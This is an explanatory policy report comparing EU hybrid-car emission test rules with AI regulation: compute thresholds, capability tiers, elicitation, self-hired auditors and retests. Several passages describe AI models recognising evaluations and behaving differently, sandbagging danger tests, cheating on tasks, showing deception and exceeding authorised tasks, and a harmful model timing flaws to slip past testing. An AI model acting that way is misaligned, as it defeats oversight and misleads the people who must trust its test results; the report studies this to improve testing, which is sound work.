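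The 80 km condition creates a notch, because a newly approved model with a range of 80 km would get a looser factor than one with 79 km. For cars near that range, the 2025 and 2027 factors differ by about 20 percentage points. For the example car, this difference amounts to 30 g/km, or up to €2,850 in fines. Manufacturers will therefore have a strong reason to reach 80 km in the test, but the freeze sets no requirement for the electric motor.

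The freeze would amend the technical rules for type approval, so it does not have to wait for the broader revision of the CO2 targets. According to Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026), it would apply retroactively from 29 November, but the European Parliament and member states can still object. LeRaffl gives 8 December as the date of the vote in the committee of national representatives.

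Objections look unlikely, since both institutions have been moving towards a freeze of their own. France and Germany agreed on one in October, also for ranges of at least 80 km. Leroy (2026) reports in *Industrie automobile* that the Parliament's environment committee included a stricter version in the position it adopted on 4 November. Cars would need to have a range of 120 km, be produced in Europe and automatically reduce their power if they had not been charged in the last 750 km. From 2030, the factor would be updated every year, and manufacturers' averages could be corrected afterwards.

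The charging condition is weak. A driver who fills a 120 km battery once every 750 km drives at most 16 per cent of the distance on mains electricity, well below the share that the meters already record. Plötz and colleagues expected even forced charging every 500 km to reduce real emissions only marginally.

The wider revision is still under negotiation. Durán (2026) reports in *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita* that the Parliament plans a further vote in December. Marin (2026) reports in *Țăile UE, aproape de un acord* that member state governments in the Council were close to a deal on 6 December that would relax the car targets and add stricter production criteria.

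Plötz and colleagues estimate that suspending the 2027 correction would add about 7 million tonnes of CO2 in Germany by 2045. Undoing the 2025 correction as well would bring the total to 23 to 25 million tonnes. The Commission's freeze is narrower than a full suspension because it ends in 2030 and excludes shorter ranges. But Plötz and colleagues assume that the EU keeps its 100 per cent target for 2035, and the extra emissions would be considerably higher under the weaker target now being negotiated.

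## How AI rules use thresholds, and what they reward

The EU's proposed freeze would treat a hybrid with 80 km of electric range more leniently than one with 79 km. AI rules contain similar thresholds, based on either the amount of computation used to train a model or the abilities it shows in tests.

Governments have mostly chosen computation as the measure for their thresholds. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, through an enormous amount of arithmetic, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why this measure suits regulators. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict access to the chips. And anyone with the right records can count the arithmetic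 operations. A developer also knows roughly how many operations it will need before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

| Rule | What counts | Who measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 training operations | developer | notification, risk assessment, model tests, incident reports, security |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | abilities, in tiers the developer defines | developer, usually with outside evaluators | more safeguards, or no release |
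| California's SB 53 | more than 10^26 training operations; revenue above $500 million for the main duties | developer | published safety framework, reports on models and incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | much the same as in California | developer | similar duties from January 2027 |
| Companies' own frameworks | dangerous abilities | developer | stronger security, limits on use |
| White House accord (voluntary) | a company's internal controls | auditors the company hires | no legal penalty |

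The developer bears most of the cost of measurement under every one of these rules.

### Counting to 10^25

*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The Act classifies such a model as posing systemic risk. The European Commission can also decide to put a model below the threshold in this class, and it can change the threshold.

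The developer does the counting. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to do it:

- From the hardware: number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilisation
- From the model: about 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens (words or pieces of words)

If a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, the second formula gives 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold. Another half a trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this.

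The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 per cent, in the developer's own best judgement. A developer could therefore honestly report 9.3 × 10^24 for a model that actually took 1.2 × 10^25. The NEDC allowed a smaller margin, letting carmakers declare a CO2 figure 4 per cent below the measured one. The margin for AI is wider because developers often have to make the estimate before training is complete. They must also document their assumptions.

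A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the classification. It may support this with benchmark results, including forecasts for a model that does not exist yet, so a low score helps the developer. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the developer, keeps the developer's duties in place while it considers the argument, and does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption.

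Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand documents and access to models, and to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. But the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up independent technical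 checks on the computation figures that developers report.

### Tiers that developers write themselves

The 10^25 threshold only determines which developers must examine their models for serious risks. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way to do this. For each major risk, such as help with biological weapons, a signatory defines measurable tiers of model capability, at least one of them above the model's current level. The signatory then specifies the safeguards each tier requires, and may release a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests.

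The code also requires tests by independent outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of this part of the code, lists two exceptions. A developer is exempt if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It is also exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

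To use the second exception, a developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. A low score can therefore help the developer avoid an outside examination. The code also requires that the developer know of no other reason to expect more risk, and it asks for a wide margin where the comparison is uncertain. These conditions limit the opportunity to exploit the exception, but the developer still runs the benchmarks and draws the conclusion.

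### American rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework that includes thresholds for dangerous abilities, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law lets companies choose the thresholds and tests in their frameworks and does not require an outside audit.

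New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's SB 53 and applies from January 2027. One document can meet many of the requirements of several of these regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a group that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary federal agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part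 of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). On that timetable, the auditors will be in place before the standards. An auditor may well find that a company has broken its own rules, but the company hires the auditor, just as carmakers paid the centres that tested their cars.

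### Who gains from staying under the line

A compute threshold is a notch, so it gives a developer a reason to change its model only if the model would otherwise end up slightly above it. Consider three planned models:

- 9 × 10^24 operations: already below the EU's line
- 1.1 × 10^25 operations: could get below it by cutting about a tenth of the training
- 3 × 10^26 operations: would have to give up about 97 per cent of the training

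Only the second developer has an easy choice, and its model would lose little ability. The third would have no competitive product left. A company at the frontier therefore has almost no reason to keep its main model below the EU's threshold, however burdensome the duties are.

More models also pass the threshold every year. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that around 20 models were above 10^25 at the end of 2024, with none known above 10^26. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold roughly every 20 months. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold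 within a few years.

According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), tens of models looked likely by April 2026 to cross the 10^25 threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text in force in late July. If it stays there, the developers with a reason to trim their models to stay under it will increasingly be small ones, whose models are far from the most dangerous.

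No developer is publicly known to have sized a model to stay below a threshold, but this is weak evidence of good behaviour because such sizing would be hard to detect. Sallee and Slemrod could find American cars clustering next to tax steps because every car had an official rating. Many AI companies do not publish their training computation, and outsiders' estimates are too rough to distinguish 0.9 × 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^25. A model just below the EU's threshold triggers no notification, although the AI Office can ask for its documentation. The EU has been able to impose fines for only four months, so developers have had little time to respond.

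### Ability that the count leaves out

The more serious problem with compute thresholds is that they can become a poor guide to a model's ability even when no one is trying to evade them. Pistillo and Villalobos examine techniques that produce more ability from the same training computation, or the same ability from less. Developers already use these techniques to make models better and cheaper. Stop-start systems widened the gap between test and road results for cars in much the same way.

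Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training on selected material. It usually sharpens abilities the model already has, but Pistillo and Villalobos find a measurable gain of about 2 per cent once it uses 14.4 per cent as much computation as the original training. They recommend counting it toward a threshold when it exceeds 15 per cent. The 2023 American executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted, but the EU counts it.

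Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. This and similar ways of reusing a model can save up to about 90% of the computation. A distilled model with an official count of 2 × 10^24 operations might therefore perform like an ordinary one with 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, the AI Act did not say how to treat such cases. The European Commission settled part of the question a few months later. Developers must count the computation used to generate private training data, but they can leave out the computation used to train the original model, which produced much of the distilled model's ability.

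The third technique is inference-time computation, in which a model works longer on each answer, tries several approaches or checks its results. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on answers than is usually efficient can replace about 99 per cent of the training computation. This extra computation happens after training, so a training threshold cannot include it. It would be far too expensive for a service with millions of users, but someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers.

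Pistillo and Villalobos describe what developers could do, without accusing any of doing it. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a compute threshold encourages companies to get models under it without making them less dangerous. The EU can partly address this because the Commission has the power to classify a model by decision. But the Commission first has to learn that a model with a low compute count is unusually capable, which requires testing.

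### A biological-weapons threshold, step by step

Some thresholds are based directly on a model's abilities rather than on the computation used to train it. In May 2024, 16 technology companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define levels at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks in which dangerous abilities trigger stronger security and tighter control over who can use a model. Companies classify their own models under these frameworks, which is fast but lacks independent verification, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026).

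Nobody can test directly whether a model would enable a biological weapons attack, so a developer first chooses tasks that stand in for parts of one. It can ask specialist questions, have the model find mistakes in laboratory plans, or run an uplift study, in which one group of people works with the model and another without it. An uplift study comes closer to the real concern than written questions, which give little evidence about practical work, but it takes more time and people. Raman and colleagues call a model's ability an imperfect proxy for risk, because risk also depends on who might misuse the model and how.

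The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most a model can do. A released model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, so testers need a version without the usual safeguards. They can also give it search tools, better instructions, more time or extra training on similar tasks. The code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires testers to be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. It also requires developers to provide sufficient staff and computing power, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

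Elicitation can change a score completely. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task in a set, and the threshold is half of the tasks. The expected results are:

- One attempt per task: 20 per cent
- Ten independent attempts, counting a task as solved if any succeeds: 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent

For the same model and the same tasks, the first result is far below the threshold and the second is far above it. Which result matters depends on the attacker, because a trained biologist may recognise the right answer among ten when a novice may not. The testers therefore have to decide which attackers they are worried about before they can score the model.

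Someone then has to turn the scores into a judgement. Models usually do well on some tasks and badly on others, and no formula converts the results into the probability of an attack. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

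If Anthropic had decided the other way, its own framework would have required the stronger protections it had promised for that level. According to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it had already accepted that the lower classification, which covers weapons that are not novel, applied to an earlier model, so its tests do not always produce the convenient answer. But Anthropic defined both thresholds, made both judgements, and had a commercial interest in the result.

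### Why a low score proves little

A successful test shows that a model can do at least this much. If it solves a difficult laboratory-planning task without having seen the answer before, it has the ability to do so. If it fails, perhaps it lacks the ability, or perhaps the testers asked badly, gave it too little time or withheld a useful tool. For a sound test this means:

measured ability ≤ true ability

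A model whose measured ability reaches the threshold has crossed it, but one whose measured ability falls short may be on either side. This uncertainty applies to every finding that a model is below a danger level, including Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2. The strength of such a finding depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability, which readers can't tell from the score alone.

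Scores can also be too high. A model may have seen the questions during training, or the tasks may be much easier than the real work they stand in for. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has good reason to look for these errors. It has less reason to look for errors that make scores too low, because thorough elicitation takes staff time and computing power, can delay a release, and may lead to a requirement for more safeguards. A team can stop early without being dishonest and still get a result that suits its employer.

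A company can change this by deciding in advance how to act when test results leave doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Under that approach, the safeguards stay in place when a weak test leaves the question open, so the developer gains by testing more thoroughly. Similarly, the safety margin the European Commission asks for must allow for the chance that testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, but the Commission does not say how large the margin must be.

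Models themselves may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which would widen the distance between measured and true ability further.

### High scores for customers, low scores for danger

Most published AI scores come from developers that want them to be high. In April 2025 Meta launched its model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to a version tuned for conversation, which Meta's announcement described as experimental. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which came 32nd when LMArena later ranked it.

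*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Publishing the best of many results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If each result has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high. Hyundai and Kia did something similar when they picked favourable fuel-economy results from many tests. The special version resembles a test car with tyres that no customer receives.

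The Maverick case, sometimes cited as a warning about AI tests in general, shows developers trying to raise a score, whereas a danger threshold rewards them for keeping one low. A company seeking a high place on a leaderboard wants to use its best version, the most suitable settings and many attempts. On a danger test, it would gain from ordinary settings and few attempts, and would have no use for a specially improved version.

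The two incentives restrain each other to some extent. Abilities that sell a model to scientists, such as planning experiments, overlap with those that worry regulators. A company that advertises record results in biology will find it awkward to report weak ones in its safety tests, and a strong danger result may impress some customers. But the company could work hard to draw out the model's abilities for the advertisement and do less for the safety report, and either choice might look reasonable on its own. Mowshowitz's agreement with the Mythos 5.2 judgement offers some reassurance, though an outside commentator depends heavily on the tests a company chooses to run and publish.

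### A release that OpenAI gave up

Developers sometimes act on test results even when doing so costs them money. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

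OpenAI ran these tests itself and could presumably have set a lower standard or tested less. It did neither, which is some evidence against the view that developers always find what suits them. The loss was limited, since a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, but missing a planned launch is still expensive when competitors release new models every few months.

The decision is weaker evidence about thresholds for dangerous abilities. Customers would soon have noticed and complained about a model that deceived them and exceeded its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon may serve nearly all its customers well, and most of the people at risk are not customers. A developer therefore has much less commercial incentive to test rigorously for that kind of danger and report a high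 score.

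## What carries over from cars to AI thresholds, and what does not

Carmakers had little commercial reason to look for test results that counted against them, and AI developers similarly have little commercial reason to look for dangerous abilities in their models. Several writers on AI regulation have made this comparison, usually citing Volkswagen's software, although the slow growth of the gap between tested and real-world CO2 emissions is often a closer match.

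### Who has compared the two

*Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) uses the Volkswagen case to discuss the regulation of algorithms in general. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) uses it to warn that an auditor who finds no bias in an algorithm has not shown that the algorithm is fair, because its owner may have presented a more acceptable version of how it works.

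*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes that a regulator certify the most capable AI models before release, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The Volkswagen case is a warning about enforcing such a scheme, since a certificate means little if the company can fake the evidence for it. Salvador calls hiding a large training run a "shallow" problem, because few data centres can host one, but considers releasing a different model from the certified one a "deep" problem. Salvador cannot yet tell how serious a problem fraudulent experiments would be.

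In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) ask when a test predicts anything about later use. They list Volkswagen alongside smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks and HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges until a later update. People designed all of these tricks, but the authors worry that AI systems could do something similar without anyone instructing them to.

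In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) draw the lesson that Volkswagen adapted to the measurement instead of to its purpose. That is true, but it describes carmakers' tuning for CO2 tests at least as well. Most of that tuning was lawful, involved no hidden switch and spread through the whole industry. One would expect the same pattern if AI developers tested a little less thoroughly than they could.

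### Ferrara's definition of an AI defeat device

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, takes the comparison furthest, arguing that several known problems in AI testing are all defeat devices. The definition has three conditions:

- Detection: some property of the input is more common in tests than in real use, or less common.
- Concealed switch: the model behaves differently when that property is present, and neither the model nor its operator discloses this.
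- Favourable gap: on the test's stated criterion, the model does better in tests than in real use.

In symbols, the third condition is:

E_test[φ] − E_use[φ] ≥ Δ > 0

φ is the result on the stated criterion, E is its average and Δ is the smallest gap that counts. Volkswagen's software meets all three conditions, since it recognised the official test, secretly switched settings and so emitted less NOx there than on the road. A model that openly refuses a dangerous request is not a defeat device, because nothing is concealed. Intention plays no part in the definition, so it can also cover behaviour that arose in training.

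Ferrara counts contaminated benchmarks, whose questions were in the model's training data, as defeat devices. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of leaked questions correctly and 60 per cent of new ones. If the whole benchmark has leaked and customers ask only new questions, the model scores 30 points higher on the benchmark than it does for customers. The three conditions formally hold, but nothing in the model detects a test. It would answer a leaked question just as well for a customer. The closest equivalent in a car is an engine tuned to the few operating points of the NEDC, because it also saves fuel whenever a driver reaches them.

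The definition also has trouble excluding models that merely do worse on unfamiliar material, as Ferrara intends. A model that does worse on unfamiliar questions is also one that does better on familiar ones, and because the definition ignores intention, it cannot separate the two cases on that basis.

Models that underperform in tests of dangerous abilities fit better, but anyone applying the definition has to decide what counts as success before calculating the gap. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks in the test and 70 per cent in use, and the threshold is 50. If success means a high score, the gap is 30 − 70, or −40 points, so the third condition fails. If success means staying below the threshold, the model passes in the test and would fail in use, so the gap is favourable. Ferrara chooses the second reading, which is reasonable, since Volkswagen also wanted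 a low number.

A model can also score low because hurried testers gave it no tools and only one attempt. Ferrara's formulas would arguably cover this case too, because tools are more common in real use and the model does better with them. The accompanying description would not, because it refers to a mechanism that detects an evaluation. Ferrara argues that the legal term "defeat device" brings decades of enforcement practice with it, but EU and British courts still disagree about whether such a device has to detect the test.

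Ferrara collects 30 documented cases and classifies 19 of them as having emerged in training, without an engineer building them in. These are Ferrara's own classifications of other people's experiments, and the paper's definition is broad, so a narrower one would leave fewer cases.

### Five mechanisms compared

The table marks a mechanism as documented if researchers have recorded it in AI, plausible if developers would gain from it and could do it, and unsupported if researchers have recorded no case and developers have little incentive.

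| In car testing | Counterpart in AI | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test flexibilities | Weak elicitation | Effect on scores documented, deliberate use plausible |
| Declared CO2 value | Developer's own test report | Thin reporting documented, understated danger plausible |
| Carmakers pay the testing centres | Developers pay evaluators or control their access | Dependence documented, softer findings plausible |
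| Inflated WLTP baseline | Inflated scores for a reference model | Unsupported |
| Outdated utility factor | Training compute as a stand-in for ability | Documented |

Just as a carmaker could choose the tyres and the temperature for a test, an AI developer can choose the tools, the instructions and the number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models which fail a task when asked plainly, without tools, often succeed with better elicitation. A claim about a model's ability that leaves out the elicitation method therefore describes only one test configuration. Developers do not always show that they tried hard enough to elicit that ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 50 per cent for elicitation because the company promises intensive effort in its framework but does not justify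 that this would match an attacker's. The NEDC at least set numerical tolerances, such as 5 per cent for the load on the rollers, whereas AI testers have no agreed tolerance for effort, so a developer could test weakly without breaking any rule.

A carmaker's declared CO2 value stood if the official test came within 4 per cent of it. In AI, there is often no official test to compare with the developer's figure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, finds that system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, often omit the test methods and sometimes the names of outside evaluators. Readers then cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Meta submitted a special version of Maverick, different from the one it released, to get a high score. A developer could plausibly do the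 same to get a low danger score, but no such case has been documented.

According to Brundage and colleagues, philanthropists and AI companies together fund most of the AI evaluators' work, and evaluators also need the companies' goodwill to get access to the next model. In one respect this dependence is worse than in car testing, because an evaluator that loses access cannot examine an unreleased model at all. A testing centre that annoyed a carmaker could lose a customer, but researchers could still hire the car and test it themselves. Brundage and colleagues document the pressure on evaluators but not particular findings that evaluators toned down.

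Brundage and colleagues draw their main warning from accounting. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from it for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Under the White House accord, AI companies will also hire their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai heads a firm that sells AI audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

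The inflated baseline does not carry over well. Carmakers gained from high WLTP figures in 2020 because later targets were percentage cuts from that year's average. Most AI thresholds are fixed levels, so they have no baseline to inflate. The closest parallel is the EU code's exception for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, since a high danger score for the earlier model makes the comparison easier to pass. But that score could also bring the earlier model extra duties before the developer gained any advantage from it.

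The utility factor has a much closer counterpart in the compute threshold, which also relies on an assumption that can be wrong even if everyone measures correctly. The assumption is that a given amount of training compute produces a given level of ability. Salvador rates the weakening of this link as another "deep" problem. However, a compute threshold errs in two directions, missing small models that have become dangerous and catching large ones that no longer stand out.

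### Where the comparison breaks down

Fuel use has a true value. A driver who writes down litres and kilometres for a few months knows it fairly well, and thousands of such drivers exposed the CO2 gap without any help from carmakers. A dangerous ability may show itself only in a rare disaster. Suppose a model doubles the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 to 2 per cent. The chance of ten years without an attack is then:

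- Without the model: 0.99^10, or 90 per cent
- With the model: 0.98^10, or 82 per cent

Ten quiet years would be likely in both cases, so they would tell regulators almost nothing about whether the model had doubled the risk.

A later, better test can partly replace the fuel log. If outsiders get a released model to do something its developer had reported it could not do, the developer's result was too low. Researchers could measure the gap between developers' scores and the best results anyone achieves over the following year. The true gap could be larger, because even the best testers may have missed something.

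Scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the developer. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. A model may seem to complete a hard task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or its environment. A car cannot lower its measured CO2 emissions by exploiting a flaw in the laboratory's software.

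Car designs also stay the same long enough to be measured. A manufacturer may sell the same approved design for years, so researchers who found that the gap jumped after redesigns could match each jump to a date. AI companies change their models far more often, sometimes while outsiders are testing them. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluations that became invalid because the company updated the model partway through, or replaced it with a weaker version when its servers were busy. An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

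Engineers can use a car's test results to calculate how it would behave in conditions they did not test. For example, they can fit the three coefficients of the road-load equation to runs that covered higher and lower speeds, then calculate the force resisting the car at 87 km/h. No comparable equation links an AI model's results on one task to its results on another.

A car's software recognises a test only if an engineer programs it to. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, frontier AI models can already distinguish evaluations from real use with high reliability without their makers intending it, and some adjust their answers.

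### More realistic tests

The WLTP roughly halved the gap between test and road results for cars with combustion engines, but did not by itself save fuel. A similar reform of AI testing would replace short questions with long tasks, and give the model the tools, time and skilled help an attacker might have.

Kovařík and colleagues calculate how much test realism can matter. In their example, a developer runs 1,000 tests on a coding model and releases it only if none reveals a security flaw. Customers then use the model for 10,000 tasks.

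- If the model produces flaws at random in 1 per cent of tasks, its chance of passing is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.
- If it produces flaws only in real use, it always passes, and extra tests make no difference.
- If it is out to cause harm but cannot tell tests from real use, its best strategy is a flaw in about 1 task in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and produces about 10 flaws if it does.

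Realistic tests therefore catch many bad models and limit what the others can do. This result depends on the tests looking exactly like real use. Kovařík and colleagues show that the benefit can vanish if real use contains even occasional details that never appear in a test.

The main difficulty is knowing how realistic a test is. The EU could check the WLTP against readings from meters in millions of cars, but nobody can check a biological-weapons test against real attacks, and a fully realistic rehearsal would itself be dangerous. So testers can make such a test look more convincing without learning whether it has become more accurate.

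### Retests by independent bodies

Retests are how American regulators caught Hyundai and Kia. Europe had no such checks on CO2 in the NEDC years.

Salvador would give an AI regulator full access to each model and the power to repeat a sample of the developer's experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones. The regulator would also build up its own private tests over time. The FAA works in a similar way, and its own pilots fly some of the test flights. Most AI evaluators, by contrast, have only the access that any customer has, according to Brundage and colleagues. Those who see a model before release usually get a few weeks at most. The specialised organisations probably employ only a few hundred people on this work.

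Evaluators can run some checks through an ordinary account so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them, just as the British government hired diesel cars so that manufacturers could not prepare them. Brundage and colleagues think that special treatment would spoil a test of how well a company detects misuse. Researchers may have to break the company's terms of use to run such a test, and car-hire firms' terms similarly forbid dynamometer tests, so the proposal includes legal protection for work in good faith. But an ordinary account does not show what the model could do without its safeguards, so testing against thresholds for dangerous abilities still requires the developer's cooperation.

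A retest also has limited use if the company can change the model the next day. Tools that compare a model's "fingerprints" over time may help detect such changes, but Salvador still considers substitution one of the hardest problems.

The most serious objection is that regulators come to rely on the companies they check. Salvador uses the FAA as a model, but Brundage and colleagues also treat it as a warning. The FAA had delegated so much that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA's interests reported undue pressure from management. Two crashes of the plane then killed 346 people. AI regulators would start with even less independent expertise. *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of audits in finance, health and environmental protection, concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make the users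 of algorithms accountable. Retests still have the best record of any remedy in cars, but they need an authority that can act on the results.

### Varied conditions

On-road testing removed the fixed speed trace that Volkswagen's software had relied on, although it is less clear how much the new test reduced emissions across the whole fleet. Even running the NEDC in a different order made a Škoda with that software emit much more NOx.

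Ferrara proposes the same approach for AI. Testers would keep the task constant, change one feature of its presentation at a time and look for a change in behaviour much larger than normal variation. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals. Nobody had validated it when Ferrara proposed it, and it can find only the kinds of trigger that testers think of. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it knows every question before answering, which is a reason to ask the questions in stages. Auditors can then also use early answers to choose later questions.

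Each use of a secret AI test, however, could make it less secret. A carmaker learns little when someone else tests its car on the road, but an AI company that runs the model on its own servers receives every question the evaluator sends. Companies often refuse to promise not to train on these questions, according to Brundage and colleagues. Someone therefore has to pay for new ones.

### Data from use

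The EU collected data from fuel meters in millions of ordinary cars, which largely settled how big the WLTP gap was. AI developers already hold records of how customers use the models on their servers, so they do not need a new meter. They would need common definitions of what to count, and outsiders would need a way to check the figures.

Definitions for monitoring AI systems after release barely exist, and even the terminology is unsettled. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that this monitoring is much less developed than testing before release. The report divides monitoring into six categories, including security, human factors and large-scale effects, which require different methods and expertise.

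Data from actual use worked best for measuring the CO2 gap in cars, but it is poorly suited to the rare, severe harms that AI thresholds most often address, because regulators cannot wait for enough disasters to calculate an average. It is more useful for common kinds of misuse, where it can show how often people ask for help with fraud or hacking and whether safeguards stop them. Conversations are also far more private than fuel consumption, and models that people run on their own computers may send no data.

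### Automatic correction

The EU has not yet tried an automatic correction for the CO2 gap. The proposed freeze of the utility factor for plug-in hybrids shows that governments may not use a formula even when they have one ready.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when an assumption behind them no longer holds, for example after a major change to the model. Gasser and colleagues would have the tests themselves expire on a set date unless a review confirms that they still measure what they should. Both ideas reverse the usual burden of proof, so a company that wants to keep relying on an old result has to show that it is still valid.

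A regulator could also correct the reported scores numerically. Suppose a developer reported that a model solved 40 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, and outsiders later got the same model to solve 52 per cent, or 1.3 times as many. If the developer reported 42 per cent for its next model, the regulator could multiply that by 1.3 and count it as 54.6 per cent, which is above a threshold of 50 per cent. Like the proposed correction for cars, this would remove the benefit of testing weakly.

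One model's ratio may not apply to the next. A carmaker's gap is an average over thousands of cars, while the AI ratio would come from a single model and a single group of outsiders. Applying that ratio could also penalise a developer for a technique that nobody had when it ran its tests. Expiry dates avoid these problems, but if companies update their models every month, a few hundred evaluators could not repeat every assessment. Limiting full retests to major changes would give companies a reason to describe their changes as minor.

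### Penalties

Volkswagen paid most of its bill in the United States, although the EU's ban on defeat devices was nearly identical. The size of the penalty mattered less than whether an authority could find the breach and impose a penalty at all. The EU's new power to fine AI developers also depends on detecting breaches.

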